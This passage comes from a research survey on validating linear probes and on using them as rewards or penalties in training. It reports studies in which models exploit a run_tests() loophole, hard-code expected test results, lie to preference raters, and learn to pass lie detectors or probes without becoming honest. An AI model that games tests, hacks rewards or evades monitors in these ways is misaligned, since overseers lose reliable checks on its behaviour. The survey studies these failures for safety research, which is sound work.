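But adding examples reliably removes only the confounds that somebody has thought of. Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day examples fixed the opposite-day case but not the chakra conversation. In Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe was nearly perfect on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' special tests, yet its AUROC was 0.171 when both answers followed a character's prompt. Something else must have caused the low score, and von Klinski and colleagues don't know what.

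Levinstein and Herrmann's objection also implies a limit on what labels can distinguish. Researchers can separate truth from common belief by adding popular misconceptions and little-known facts, but they can't separate it from the labellers' own beliefs, because the labellers would have to correctly label statements they are wrong about. This is the most important confound for a probe meant to check claims that people can't check themselves.

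Using a larger model may not solve the problem either. Truth probes transferred better in larger LLaMA-2 models, and lie detectors did better on prompted lies in more capable models. But among the Gemma 3 models that Lampinen and colleagues tested, the flips were largest at 27 billion parameters, somewhat weaker at 12 billion, and nearly absent at 4 billion. A larger model may represent truth more clearly on short prompts but also adapt more readily to the role it is given in a conversation.

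The new probe's results so far come from single questions with the character described in the prompt. Researchers could also run it on two harder existing tests: Cooney and colleagues' 13 models, where no prompt asks for a lie, and the chakra conversation, where the model drifts into its role over several turns. Good results on both would make the case for broader training data much stronger.

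## What happens when a score is optimised

The sixth premise is that a score still measures what it is meant to measure once people select outputs by it or train a policy to raise it. This premise can fail even if the first five hold, because optimisation changes which outputs the score ranks. The economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in British monetary policy in 1975. Goodhart's law, which Cundy and Gleave (2025) quote in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

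### The cheaper part of the score rises more

Suppose a score is the sum of two parts,

S = T + C

where T comes from the target and C from a confound. Suppose also that T and C vary independently and normally across a model's answers, with standard deviations σ_T and σ_C. If a developer picks an answer because it scores s above average, the expected gains are

- in T: s · σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_C²)
- in C: s · σ_C² / (σ_T² + σ_C²)

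The part of the score that varies more across answers contributes more of the gain. In the worked example, a unit of correctness added 0.45 to the score and a unit of length added 0.89. If correctness and length varied equally across answers, their contributions to the score would have variances of 0.2 and 0.8, so four fifths of any gain in the score would come from length.

Training splits the gain in the same way. Shifting the mean of a normally distributed quantity by m, without changing its variance σ², moves the policy away from the original model by a KL divergence of m²/(2σ²). The same shift therefore requires less KL divergence when the variance is larger. Dividing the rise between T and C in proportion to their variances raises the total by a given amount with the least KL divergence.

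On these assumptions the target still improves, but more slowly than the score does. The target can get worse if a few bad outputs score very high. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, in which the score is 0.6 times the output's acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious feature.

| Output | Probability | Acceptability | Spurious feature | Score |
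|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Across random samples, this score correlates at 0.88 with acceptability, so it would pass most tests on a fixed set of examples. But the worst output has the highest score, and best-of-n sampling selects it more often as n grows.

| Candidates | Average acceptability of the choice | Chance of choosing C |
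|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 8% |
| 16 | 0.76 | 28% |
| 100 | 0.47 | 87% |

With 19 or more candidates, choosing by the score is worse on average than taking a random sample.

### Overoptimisation of reward models

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this rise and fall in ordinary reward models. They used one fixed reward model in place of human raters, called its score the gold reward, and trained other reward models on its preferences. As they optimised against those models, the gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, then levelled off or fell.

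Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the limit depends on the amount of preference data. If the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the average gain from optimisation can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The K term follows from the cost formula above, since a budget of K pays for a shift of σ√(2K). The other term reflects how little the data covers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of N normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log N) above average.

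In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller reward models and up to 300,000 comparisons, a formula of this shape fitted the results closely. It implies that increasing the KL budget K beyond roughly log(pM) stops helping, and that more data raises the ceiling slowly. With p = 1, going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons raises it by about 8%.

The theory treats answers as unrelated, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. A probe generalises from shared features, so these exact limits don't apply to it, but the broader lesson probably does. A probe's ability to learn from few labels helps when it is only used to read representations, but gives little assurance about how hard a developer can optimise its score.

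The part of a reward that is easiest to improve can rise first. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined short training runs on mathematics, where format was easier to improve than the mathematics itself. The features that grew along with the reward mostly responded to formatting, and one that responds to paragraph breaks had a correlation of 0.93 with reward. The models became much better at giving right answers in the required format, but only modestly better when the grading ignored format.

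Optimisation can also raise the easily earned part of a score while performance on the target task gets worse. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that could earn separate points for searching, citing sources and following a format. Its training score reached about 0.50 while its accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a policy trained on surface features of legal writing lengthened its answers until they hit the generation limit. Its accuracy fell on every task, and to zero on nine of them.

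Rewording a model's answers can show how much of a gain in reward comes from style. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) studies process reward models, which score the steps of a model's reasoning. Training raised a policy's average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, but rewording its answers without changing the reasoning lowered the reward to 0.472. About 43% of the gain therefore came from style. The rest doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, because in another comparison the reward rose above 0.8 while accuracy stayed near zero.

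### Six uses in order of pressure

A probe can be safe in one use and harmful in another, depending on what its score can affect.

| Use | What the score can change |
|---|---|
| Reading | Nothing the model writes |
| Best-of-n | Which finished answer the user gets |
| Baseline in training | How noisy the training is, but not its goal |
| Factor multiplied with a verifier | How much a verified answer earns |
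| Reward | Which answers become more likely |
| Gradients through the probe | The activations, by the most direct route |

The training algorithm receives only one number for each finished answer when a probe's score is the reward. If gradients also pass through the probe, they provide information about how to change the activations to move that number. For a linear probe, the gradient is the probe's direction d, so training can shift activations straight along it.

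### A baseline that only reduces noise

Reinforcement learning usually subtracts a baseline b from the reward R, so that each answer y to a prompt x changes the policy's weights in proportion to

(R − b) · ∇log π(y|x)

If 90% of answers to an easy question are right, a baseline of 0.9 gives a right answer +0.1 and a wrong one −0.9. The update then reflects whether an answer was better than expected. As long as b doesn't depend on y, its average effect is zero:

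Σ π(y|x) · b · ∇log π(y|x) = b · ∇Σ π(y|x) = b · ∇1 = 0

A bad baseline makes training noisier but doesn't change what training favours on average, so a probe that mostly measures length can do little harm as a baseline.

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) introduced POISE, an algorithm that uses a probe in this way. The policy writes two answers to each prompt. A linear regression predicts the average reward for that prompt from the policy's activations near the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning, and from how uncertain the model was about its tokens. Each answer's baseline comes from the other answer, which keeps b independent of y. Choi and colleagues refit the regression on recent answers throughout training.

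The table shows average scores on 17 benchmarks for two models. RLOO takes its baseline from the reward of the other answer, and DAPO compares eight answers to each prompt.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.16 | 34.79 |
| RLOO | 56.42 | 48.32 |
| DAPO | 56.75 | 47.96 |
| POISE | 58.10 | 49.92 |

Computing the baseline from the answer being judged breaks the guarantee. Training then raises the average of R − b(y), which rewards the policy for answers with a low probe score. In a separate mathematics test with one answer per prompt, a probe given only the prompt reached 47.5, while a probe given the answer as well reached 40.7. The full method, with two answers per prompt, reached 50.1.

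The regression in POISE stayed about equally accurate throughout training, which is good evidence that refitting can keep a probe up to date as a policy changes. But POISE doesn't reward the policy for raising the probe's score, so this result isn't evidence that the probe would stay accurate if it were used as a reward.

### The Countdown study

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford course project, gives the clearest comparison of several uses. The project trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target, using each exactly once. A program checks the equation and gives 1 if it is correct, 0.1 if it is readable but wrong, and 0 otherwise.

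They took a model already trained on worked solutions and gave it 100 steps of reinforcement learning, with the program's score as the reward. They fitted a logistic regression probe to the activation at the token that closes the model's reasoning, just before it answers. On held-out problems, the probe predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.98, up from about 0.91 before the reinforcement learning. Among answers to the same problem, which is the comparison that matters for selection, the average AUROC was 0.93.

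The probe worked well for estimating accuracy and selecting answers. Its average score was within 0.4 percentage points of the model's accuracy. When the model answered only if the score passed a threshold, which about half its attempts did, 98% of its answers were right. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Sampling until an attempt scored above 0.95 did about as well and took 6.3 attempts on average.

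Yeung and Ramaswamy also checked whether the model's activations carried information about the right answer that was missing from its text. The model often gave several answers in one response, and sometimes replaced a right one with a wrong one. A similar probe, fitted at the start of each answer, averaged 0.86 on the right answers and 0.15 on the wrong ones that replaced them. This probe therefore found no lasting trace of the right answer in the activations.

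Next they made the probe's probability the only reward. They kept the probe's weights fixed and read the activations from a copy of the policy that they reloaded each round. No gradients passed through the probe. One run started from the model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning, and the other from the model that had not.

| Step | Probe score, first run | Accuracy, first run | Probe score, second run | Accuracy, second run |
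|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57% | 0.47 | 30% |
| 20 | 0.56 | 58% | 0.86 | 19% |
| 40 | 0.69 | 53% | 0.96 | 22% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 39% | 0.99 | 20% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32% | 0.99 | 17% |

Accuracy during training fell by 25 points in the first run. The accuracy of the model's first answer on held-out problems fell by 31 points in the first run and by 22 in the second. A developer who stopped the first run at step 20 would have seen a higher score with no loss of accuracy.

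The confound seems to have been the style of the reasoning. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted how many of seven kinds of stock phrase, such as "let me", "step by step" and "therefore", appeared in each response. Before the probe became the reward, 15% of responses contained at least three kinds, and the count's correlation with correctness was 0.32. After the second run, every response contained at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. Given the numbers 62, 58, 89 and 68 and a target of 25, the model answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84, not 25.

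The fall in correlation is weaker evidence than the spread of the phrases, because a correlation tends to shrink when nearly all responses look alike and few are correct. A more direct test would be to rewrite right and wrong solutions in the same neutral style and refit the probe. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggested this but didn't try it.

They also tested steering before and after the first run. Before the run, adding the probe's direction changed accuracy by between −7 and +2 points compared with adding a random direction, depending on strength. They count this as no effect. After the run, the difference was +8 points at the middle strength. A second direction, which predicted correctness but hadn't been optimised in training, gave −1.5 points. They conclude that training made the probe's direction partly control the model's answers.

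The evidence for this possibility is thin. With roughly 100 cases per condition, an 8-point difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, and at the highest strength the difference was −5 points. Most of the 8-point gap also arose because the random direction lowered accuracy from 23.7% to 17.0%, while the probe's direction raised it only to 25.3%.

Two more limited uses of the probe avoided the collapse. The first multiplied the probe's score by the program's score, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1, whatever its probe score. The second used the probe to choose the best four of every eight responses for training, while the program alone supplied the reward. The model's first answers were right 61.1% and 59.8% of the time, respectively, compared with 58.3% after ordinary training, though neither gain was statistically significant. Both methods need a verifier, so they don't help when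 the probe is the only signal. Yeung and Ramaswamy also propose using the probe as a baseline, but didn't test this.

A model with 0.5 billion parameters is very small by current standards. The results for reading and selecting held up on a slightly larger version with 1.5 billion parameters, where the probe's AUROC was 0.974 and best-of-16 gained 8.6 points. Yeung and Ramaswamy ran the reward experiments and the later steering tests only on the smaller model, with one puzzle, one training algorithm and a weak penalty for drifting from the original model. Prasad and colleagues reduced hallucinations with probe rewards in a much larger model, helped by extra rules and a fixed copy of the original, so collapse isn't inevitable.

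### Penalties for reward hacking

A probe can also supply a penalty on top of another reward. Most of the policy's reward then comes from the task, so the policy can increase its total reward by doing the task better as well as by changing the probe's score.

In a benchmark from late 2025, Aria Wong, Josh Engels and Neel Nanda trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with the same `run_tests()` loophole as in the placebo experiment. Without any intervention, the model exploited the loophole on about 79% of test problems. With a penalty from a linear probe, the rate was 0% across three runs. The probe classified only 80% of answers correctly during training, but it worked better than a simulated detector with 90% accuracy, for which the exploit rate averaged 15%.

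Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) reported less encouraging results in the follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds and fitted the main probes to data from other tasks. Most runs ended in reward hacking despite the penalty, and the models solved slightly fewer problems than before training. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy matched or beat the real ones.

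The likely reason is that the simulated detectors made their mistakes at random. If such a detector catches nine hacks in ten, a hack earns an estimated average reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt, and the policy can't change a hack's chance of being caught. A real probe's mistakes follow a pattern, which the policy can learn to exploit during training. A probe's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a penalty.

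The training data explains part of the difference between the two studies. The original probe was trained on examples of this loophole and two similar ones. When Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on answers from three runs that had ended in hacking, it strongly suppressed hacking in later runs, including ones with new seeds. This approach requires the developer to know about the loophole already, and closing the loophole may then be easier than training a probe.

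Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, wrote 80 pairs of sentences about situations outside programming, each pair contrasting a shortcut with proper work. They computed a direction as the difference of means from 60 of the pairs, without using any examples of hacking. It separated hacked programs from others with an AUROC of 0.97. Placebo directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored only 0.51 to 0.57, which is good evidence of specificity.

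During training, they compared each answer's shortcut score with those of other answers to the same prompt. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average. For answers with positive z, they either subtracted a penalty from the reward r or multiplied the reward by a factor:

r − 2z or r · (1 − 2σ(z))

They write that they took the score from the prompt's last token. But that activation is the same for every answer to a prompt, so they presumably used a token from the answer.

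The table shows how often the trained models hacked when they could, and how many new problems they solved when they couldn't.

| Intervention | Phi-4-mini hacked | Phi-4-mini solved | Llama-3.2-3B hacked | Llama-3.2-3B solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Direction removed as the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty subtracted | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
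| Penalty from a language model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Reward multiplied | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

The multiplied form is harsher than a discount, which is how Wu and Tang describe it, because the factor is negative whenever z is positive and σ(z) is therefore above 0.5. A successful hack earns 3.5. At z = 1, subtraction reduces that to 1.5, still more than the 0.5 for a program that runs but fails its tests, while multiplication reduces it to −1.6. At half the strength, the factor stays positive, and Phi-4-mini still hacked 84% of the time.

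The harshness did little visible damage when there was no loophole. Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of those problems with the method and 15.2% without it. Two Qwen models showed similar reductions in hacking. Wu and Tang also found that the shortcut direction barely changed during ordinary training, with cosines of at least 0.99 between the directions before and after. But they measured this in models trained without the penalty, so it doesn't show that the direction stays stable when the penalty is applied.

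Both groups also found that making honest success easier reduced hacking. Wong and colleagues saw less hacking when they included easier problems. Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, and hacking took over sooner as they tightened the limit. In terms of Goodhart's law, a developer can make the target easier to raise as well as making the confound harder to raise.

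### Choosing training data or passing gradients

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used probes in two different ways to make Gemma-3-1B less toxic. Their linear probes predicted whether a text classifier would label a response as toxic.

In the gentler method, the original model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 toxic comments. The probe marked the least toxic response as preferred and the most toxic as rejected, and DPO trained the model on those pairs. The probe scored responses only before training, so the model got no feedback from it on new ones. The share of toxic responses fell from 23% to 14%. Using the text classifier to choose the pairs instead lowered it to 11%.

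For the more direct method, Wehner and Fritz trained the model to imitate toxic comments and added the probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss, letting gradients pass through the frozen probe. Toxicity rose from 22% to 38% with imitation alone and to 35% with the probe's penalty added. They measured toxicity on 100 prompts and ran each experiment only once, so the penalty may have had no effect: the difference is three responses.

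They also tested whether probes could still detect toxicity afterwards.

| Training | Probe used in training | Probes held out | Probes refitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs from the text classifier | none | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, pairs from one probe | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Imitation, no penalty | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Imitation, gradients through one probe | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |

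These AUROCs suggest that toxicity remained easy to detect in both probe-trained models. But an AUROC can't show whether training lowered every score, which would keep an alarm with a fixed threshold from going off. Wehner and Fritz think something like this happened with the second method, and suggest resetting the threshold.

### Lie detectors in preference learning

Cundy and Gleave studied a setting where raters tend to prefer a lie unless someone catches it. They built 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a true answer and an answer that contradicts the background. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

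1. Use 5% of the examples, with reliable labels, to fit a logistic regression to Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of the answer.
2. Run this lie detector on the other examples. Assign 2 points to a lie it misses, 1 to a true answer, and −1 to a lie it catches.
3. Choose the preferred answer in each pair at random, with the odds set by the points. A missed lie beats the truth about 73% of the time, while a caught lie usually loses.
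4. Train a policy on these preferences, using either DPO or GRPO. With GRPO, a reward model first learns the preferences and then scores new answers as the policy writes them.

The detector always reads the original model's activations and is used only for labelling. If it caught a fixed share t of lies, lying would earn 2 − 3t points on average, so honesty would score higher whenever t exceeded a third. In practice, GRPO needed a detector that caught a much larger share of lies.

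Three conditions favoured honesty. The most important for GRPO was a detector that caught more than about 90% of lies. With one that caught 95%, only 8% of the policy's answers were lies. The second was a strong penalty for drifting from an honest reference model. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, the lying rate fell towards zero as Cundy and Gleave strengthened the penalty. The third was training with DPO, which kept the lying rate below 25% for realistic detectors, probably because DPO learns from a fixed set of answers and never gets feedback on the policy's own answers.

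*The Obfuscation Atlas* studied a programming task where models could cheat by writing the expected test results into their code. Training reliably produced honest models when the penalties for drift and for being flagged by a lie detector were both strong enough. Under other conditions, training against a lie detector can produce models that pass the detector without being honest.

Meeting the conditions has drawbacks. Cundy and Gleave's detector caught about 68% of lies when it wrongly flagged one true answer in 1,000, and about 91% when it wrongly flagged one in 100, but every flag in their scheme goes to an expensive reviewer. They also doubt that developers of the largest models will accept a strong penalty for drift, since recent training methods for reasoning have been weakening it. Llama-3.1-8B was also fairly honest already, which made it a favourable starting point.

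### Should developers train on a model's internals?

Critics call training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", a phrase that Wehner and Fritz trace to a 2025 post by Zvi Mowshowitz. Their main argument is that auditors need a held-out test. If a developer trains a model's behaviour, an auditor can still examine its written reasoning, and if the developer trains that as well, the auditor can still examine its activations. Once the developer also trains on the activations, a clean reading might mean that the model has improved or only that training has changed the reading.

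The critics also worry that companies may adopt any method that seems to solve reward hacking unless someone has already shown that it damages their detectors. Once they have adopted it, the detectors that could have revealed the damage might no longer work.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replies that this is an empirical question. All training optimises an imperfect proxy for what the developer wants, and he sees no reason in principle why training on behaviour should be acceptable but training on activations should not. There are also many tools for examining a model's internals. If linear probes for one concept stop working, probes for other concepts or more expressive tools might still work. He adds that nobody has yet shown interpretability to be reliable enough for a final test, so it isn't clear how much there is to lose.

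Nanda's reply is a persuasive case for research, but a less persuasive one for using these methods in important models now, because a developer would first need to settle the questions it leaves open. Nanda doesn't argue for such use, and says he doesn't know whether it would do more good than harm. He also expected the engineering involved to discourage companies from trying it soon. Others disagreed, pointing out that an ordinary reward model is already a linear read-out of a network's activations.

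Nanda is more worried about probes that developers refit during training than about frozen ones. Training against a frozen probe might make that probe unreliable, but researchers can probably fit a new one afterwards. If the developer refits the probe every 100 steps, each new version penalises whatever linear trace of the property remains. Over many rounds, this could teach the model to represent the property in a form that no linear probe can read. Unfortunately, refitting probably also makes the penalty more effective.

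There is still little evidence on this distinction. Wehner and Fritz found that refitted probes worked well after a model was trained against a frozen one, as Nanda would predict, but they tested this in only one small model. POISE constantly refits its probe without losing accuracy, but uses it only as a baseline. A proper test would use the same probe as a reward in both ways, then compare how well new probes detect the property.

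Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* takes the most optimistic position, though it concedes that simply passing gradients through a probe tends to make the probe unreliable without fixing the behaviour. It proposes "not fighting backprop", which means designing the training so that changing the behaviour is easier than getting round the tool. Its main example is running the reward probe on a frozen copy of the model.

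Goodfire suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and auditing with another, so that the audit remains a held-out test. The training tools need to use little compute because they run constantly, while an audit before release can use slower, more thorough ones. Goodfire acknowledges that the idea is untested, and that both sets of tools could fail together if they share assumptions about how models represent information.

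A reward probe and an auditing tool could also fail together if they are fitted to the same labels. Even when the reward probe reads a frozen copy, the policy can change its text to exploit a confound, as the stock phrases in Countdown suggest. The auditing tool might give the same phrases high scores, even if its design is different. Wehner and Fritz's held-out probes, for example, were trained on different comments labelled by the same toxicity classifier, so they would probably share its mistakes.

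## What would count as a validated probe

A probe is valid for a particular use if good evidence supports the conclusion people draw from its score in that use. The Countdown probe was valid for estimating a model's accuracy and for choosing among its answers, but not as a reward, because training on its score made the model worse. Bandalos (2018), in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, quotes a similar definition from the testing standards of three American professional associations, which ties validity to the proposed use of a test's scores. Anyone who claims that a probe is valid therefore has to specify the model, layer, kind of input and decision that depends on the score.

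### Measuring what nobody can observe directly

An employer can validate a typing test by timing new typists at work, but tests of anxiety, intelligence or helpfulness have no equivalent check. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called an attribute like these a *construct*. They proposed working out what else should be true if a test measures the construct, then checking as many of those predictions as possible.

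They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores also correlate at 0.45 with other students' ratings of how tense each student is, and hardly at all with career aims or social class, then anxiety explains the pattern rather than ambition.

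*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) turned this reasoning into two requirements. A measure has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other ways of measuring the same trait, and *discriminant validity* if it doesn't agree too closely with measures of different traits. In one of the paper's examples, a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of honesty correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of courtesy, but at only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty. The ratings seem to have mostly measured something the rating method added, such as how much the classmates liked each child.

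A probe's method includes its labellers, its prompt template and the model that wrote its examples. Two helpfulness probes fitted to the same labels may agree because they share a method, as the classmates' ratings did. Better evidence would be a helpfulness probe that agrees more closely with a different kind of helpfulness measure than with a politeness probe built the same way.

A validated probe must also have *incremental validity*. The psychologist John Hunsley credits this requirement to Lee Sechrest, who argued in 1963 that a test meant for practical use must improve on predictions from information that is already easy to get.

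### Agreement with independent judgements

A probe may only reproduce the quirks of the people who labelled its data. To rule this out, researchers can have different people judge new answers, preferably by a different method, without seeing the probe's scores. The probe passes if it agrees with these judges nearly as well as two separate groups of judges agree with each other.

Cronbach and Meehl also recommend estimating how much of a score reflects the construct instead of declaring the test valid or invalid. Suppose a helpfulness score correlates at 0.5 with how often people complete a task using the answer, and at 0.6 with length. Squaring each correlation gives the share of the score's variance associated with that measure. If length is no part of helpfulness, at least 36% of the variance is irrelevant, so at most 64% reflects helpfulness. The lower bound is 25%, but it is tentative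 because task completion could also depend on something other than helpfulness.

Agreement can also be suspiciously high. Cronbach and Meehl say they would distrust an intelligence question that correlated at 0.95 with schoolchildren's ages. The nearly perfect probe for copied sums deserved the same suspicion, since a string match could also detect the copying.

### Control tasks

A flexible probe can memorise its labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this in ELMo, an early language model. The real task is to identify each word's part of speech. In the *control task*, each distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

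| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large network could have reached that accuracy largely by memorising words. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

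Selectivity may reflect the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that one probe reached 74.5% on the control task, which uses random labels. That result would make it the least selective probe tested, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random labels comes only from the probe, since the representation may make some random tasks easier to learn.

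Shuffled labels and ordinary control tasks rule out memorisation but not confounds, so a direction that measures only length could still be highly selective. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict whether inserting an activation from a model's written reasoning will produce a correct direct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the paper shuffles labels only among activations at the same position. A probe that detects only position would do equally well on the real and shuffled labels. All 50 of the main probes did better on the real ones, by an average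 of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5 7B. To control for length in a helpfulness probe, a researcher could shuffle labels among answers of similar length.

### Random concepts and placebo directions

Fitting a probe always produces a direction, even if the labels are meaningless. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) addressed this problem in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, where they tested whether an image classifier uses concepts such as stripes to recognise zebras. They fitted a direction that separates striped images from random ones, then calculated the share of zebra images for which a small step along that direction would raise the classifier's "zebra" score.

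A direction fitted on random images also produces a value for this measure. Kim and colleagues therefore refitted the stripes direction, typically 500 times, against different sets of random images, and used a t-test to check whether the average value differed from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds directions that separate one random set from another, and compares the two groups of results.

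*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) reports that the t-test underestimates how much directions fitted to noise vary. It recommends shuffling the labels, refitting the direction, and repeating this many times. If k of N shuffled directions do at least as well as the real one, then

p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

A small p-value rules out an accident of fitting, but not a weak direction.

Placebo directions are a harder test, as the contrast between vampires and werewolves showed. A fair comparison uses several placebos, each fitted at the same layer as the target direction, with the same method and number of examples. Since the sign of a placebo is arbitrary, the researcher should score each one with whichever sign does better. The target direction passes if it beats every placebo by a margin fixed in advance.

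### Baselines that see only the text

Incremental validity requires comparing the probe with cheaper sources of information, such as the answer's length, a small text classifier fitted to the same labels, or the model's own written rating. Let r₁ be the correlation of the probe's score with the target, r₂ that of the baseline, and r₁₂ the correlation between the two. Adding the probe to the baseline in a linear regression increases the share of variance explained by

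(r₁ − r₂r₁₂)² / (1 − r₁₂²)

If the probe and the baseline each correlate at 0.4 with quality and at 0.8 with each other, the probe alone explains 16% of the variance in quality but adds less than 2 percentage points to what the baseline explains.

This test can't replace the one for discriminant validity. In the worked example, the score s was (correctness + 2 × length)/√5, so

correctness = √5·s − 2 × length

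A regression given both the score and the length would predict correctness perfectly, even if length alone predicted nothing. The probe therefore has excellent incremental validity over length, but ranking answers by its score alone will still place the long wrong answer above the short right one.

### Edited pairs and new domains

Researchers can test whether length confounds a probe's score by editing an answer in two separate ways. One edit adds padding without making the answer more helpful, and the other inserts a serious error without changing the length. The padding should barely change the score, while the error should clearly lower it.

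Before the padding test, the researcher should set the largest tolerable change. The probe should pass only if the whole confidence interval for the change falls below that limit. A non-significant change isn't enough, because a small test can miss a large effect.

Testing a probe on new domains can reveal confounds that edited pairs miss, because edited pairs test only the confounds that somebody has thought of. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds a direction from 16 pairs of prompts and tests it on four separate datasets, including real chatbot conversations and school mathematics problems. Each domain needs its own result, since an average can hide a failure in one of them.

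The probe must also be tested at the same position where it will be used. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) trained probes for four states, including wellbeing and interest, in eight models. Asking a model to rate its own state shifted the probe's score at the start of the model's next reply by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. Asking about the length of its last response shifted the score just as much. A helpfulness probe tested on plain answers may therefore be invalid if the developer later adds "Was that helpful?" and reads the activation after the question.

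### Calibration

If people will read the score as a probability, researchers should group new answers by score and compare each group's average score with its share of good answers. With 100 answers scored near 0.8, the observed share could be off by 8 percentage points by chance.

The mix of good and bad answers also has to match the mix in use. Suppose a probe fitted on equal numbers of dangerous and safe answers gives an answer a 0.8 probability of being dangerous, which is odds of 4 to 1. If 1% of answers in use are dangerous, and the answers otherwise resemble the fitting data, the odds become 4 × 1/99, or a probability of about 4%.

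Calibration matters less for selection, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores.

### Steering, ablation and a withheld measure

A probe for a state of the model, such as an intention to deceive, should also pass a steering or ablation test. Martorell and Bianchi steered each model in opposite directions along each probe, then had another model choose which of the two responses sounded happier, more interested, more focused or more impulsive. It chose correctly in 63% to 97% of comparisons, depending on the model and the state. Their baseline was a pair of unsteered responses. Placebo directions that disturb the text as much would be a stricter baseline.

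Once a probe's score becomes a reward, researchers also need a measure that is kept out of training. Cronbach and Meehl describe the same issue in schools. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as their test score, the test still measures something useful, but if only the score rises, the test is a poor measure of ability. The withheld measure corresponds to the schoolwork. It should share no labels or labellers with the probe, and the probe passes if this measure improves along with the reward throughout training.

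### Why each concept needs its own control

A control can support one direction and undermine another built the same way. Martorell and Bianchi asked models to rate their own states, such as happiness, from 0 to 9 while steering the models along the matching probe. In two Llama models, they repeated this with 20 random directions of the same length. The table shows how far the rating moved between negative and positive steering. The random column gives the largest movement, up or down.

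| Model and state | Along the probe | Largest of 20 random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, wellbeing | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3B, interest | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3B, focus | 2.77 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3B, impulsivity | 1.53 | 1.27 |
| Llama 1B, wellbeing | 5.17 | 2.61 |
| Llama 1B, interest | 0.70 | 3.83 |
| Llama 1B, focus | −0.03 | 3.96 |
| Llama 1B, impulsivity | 1.28 | 2.81 |

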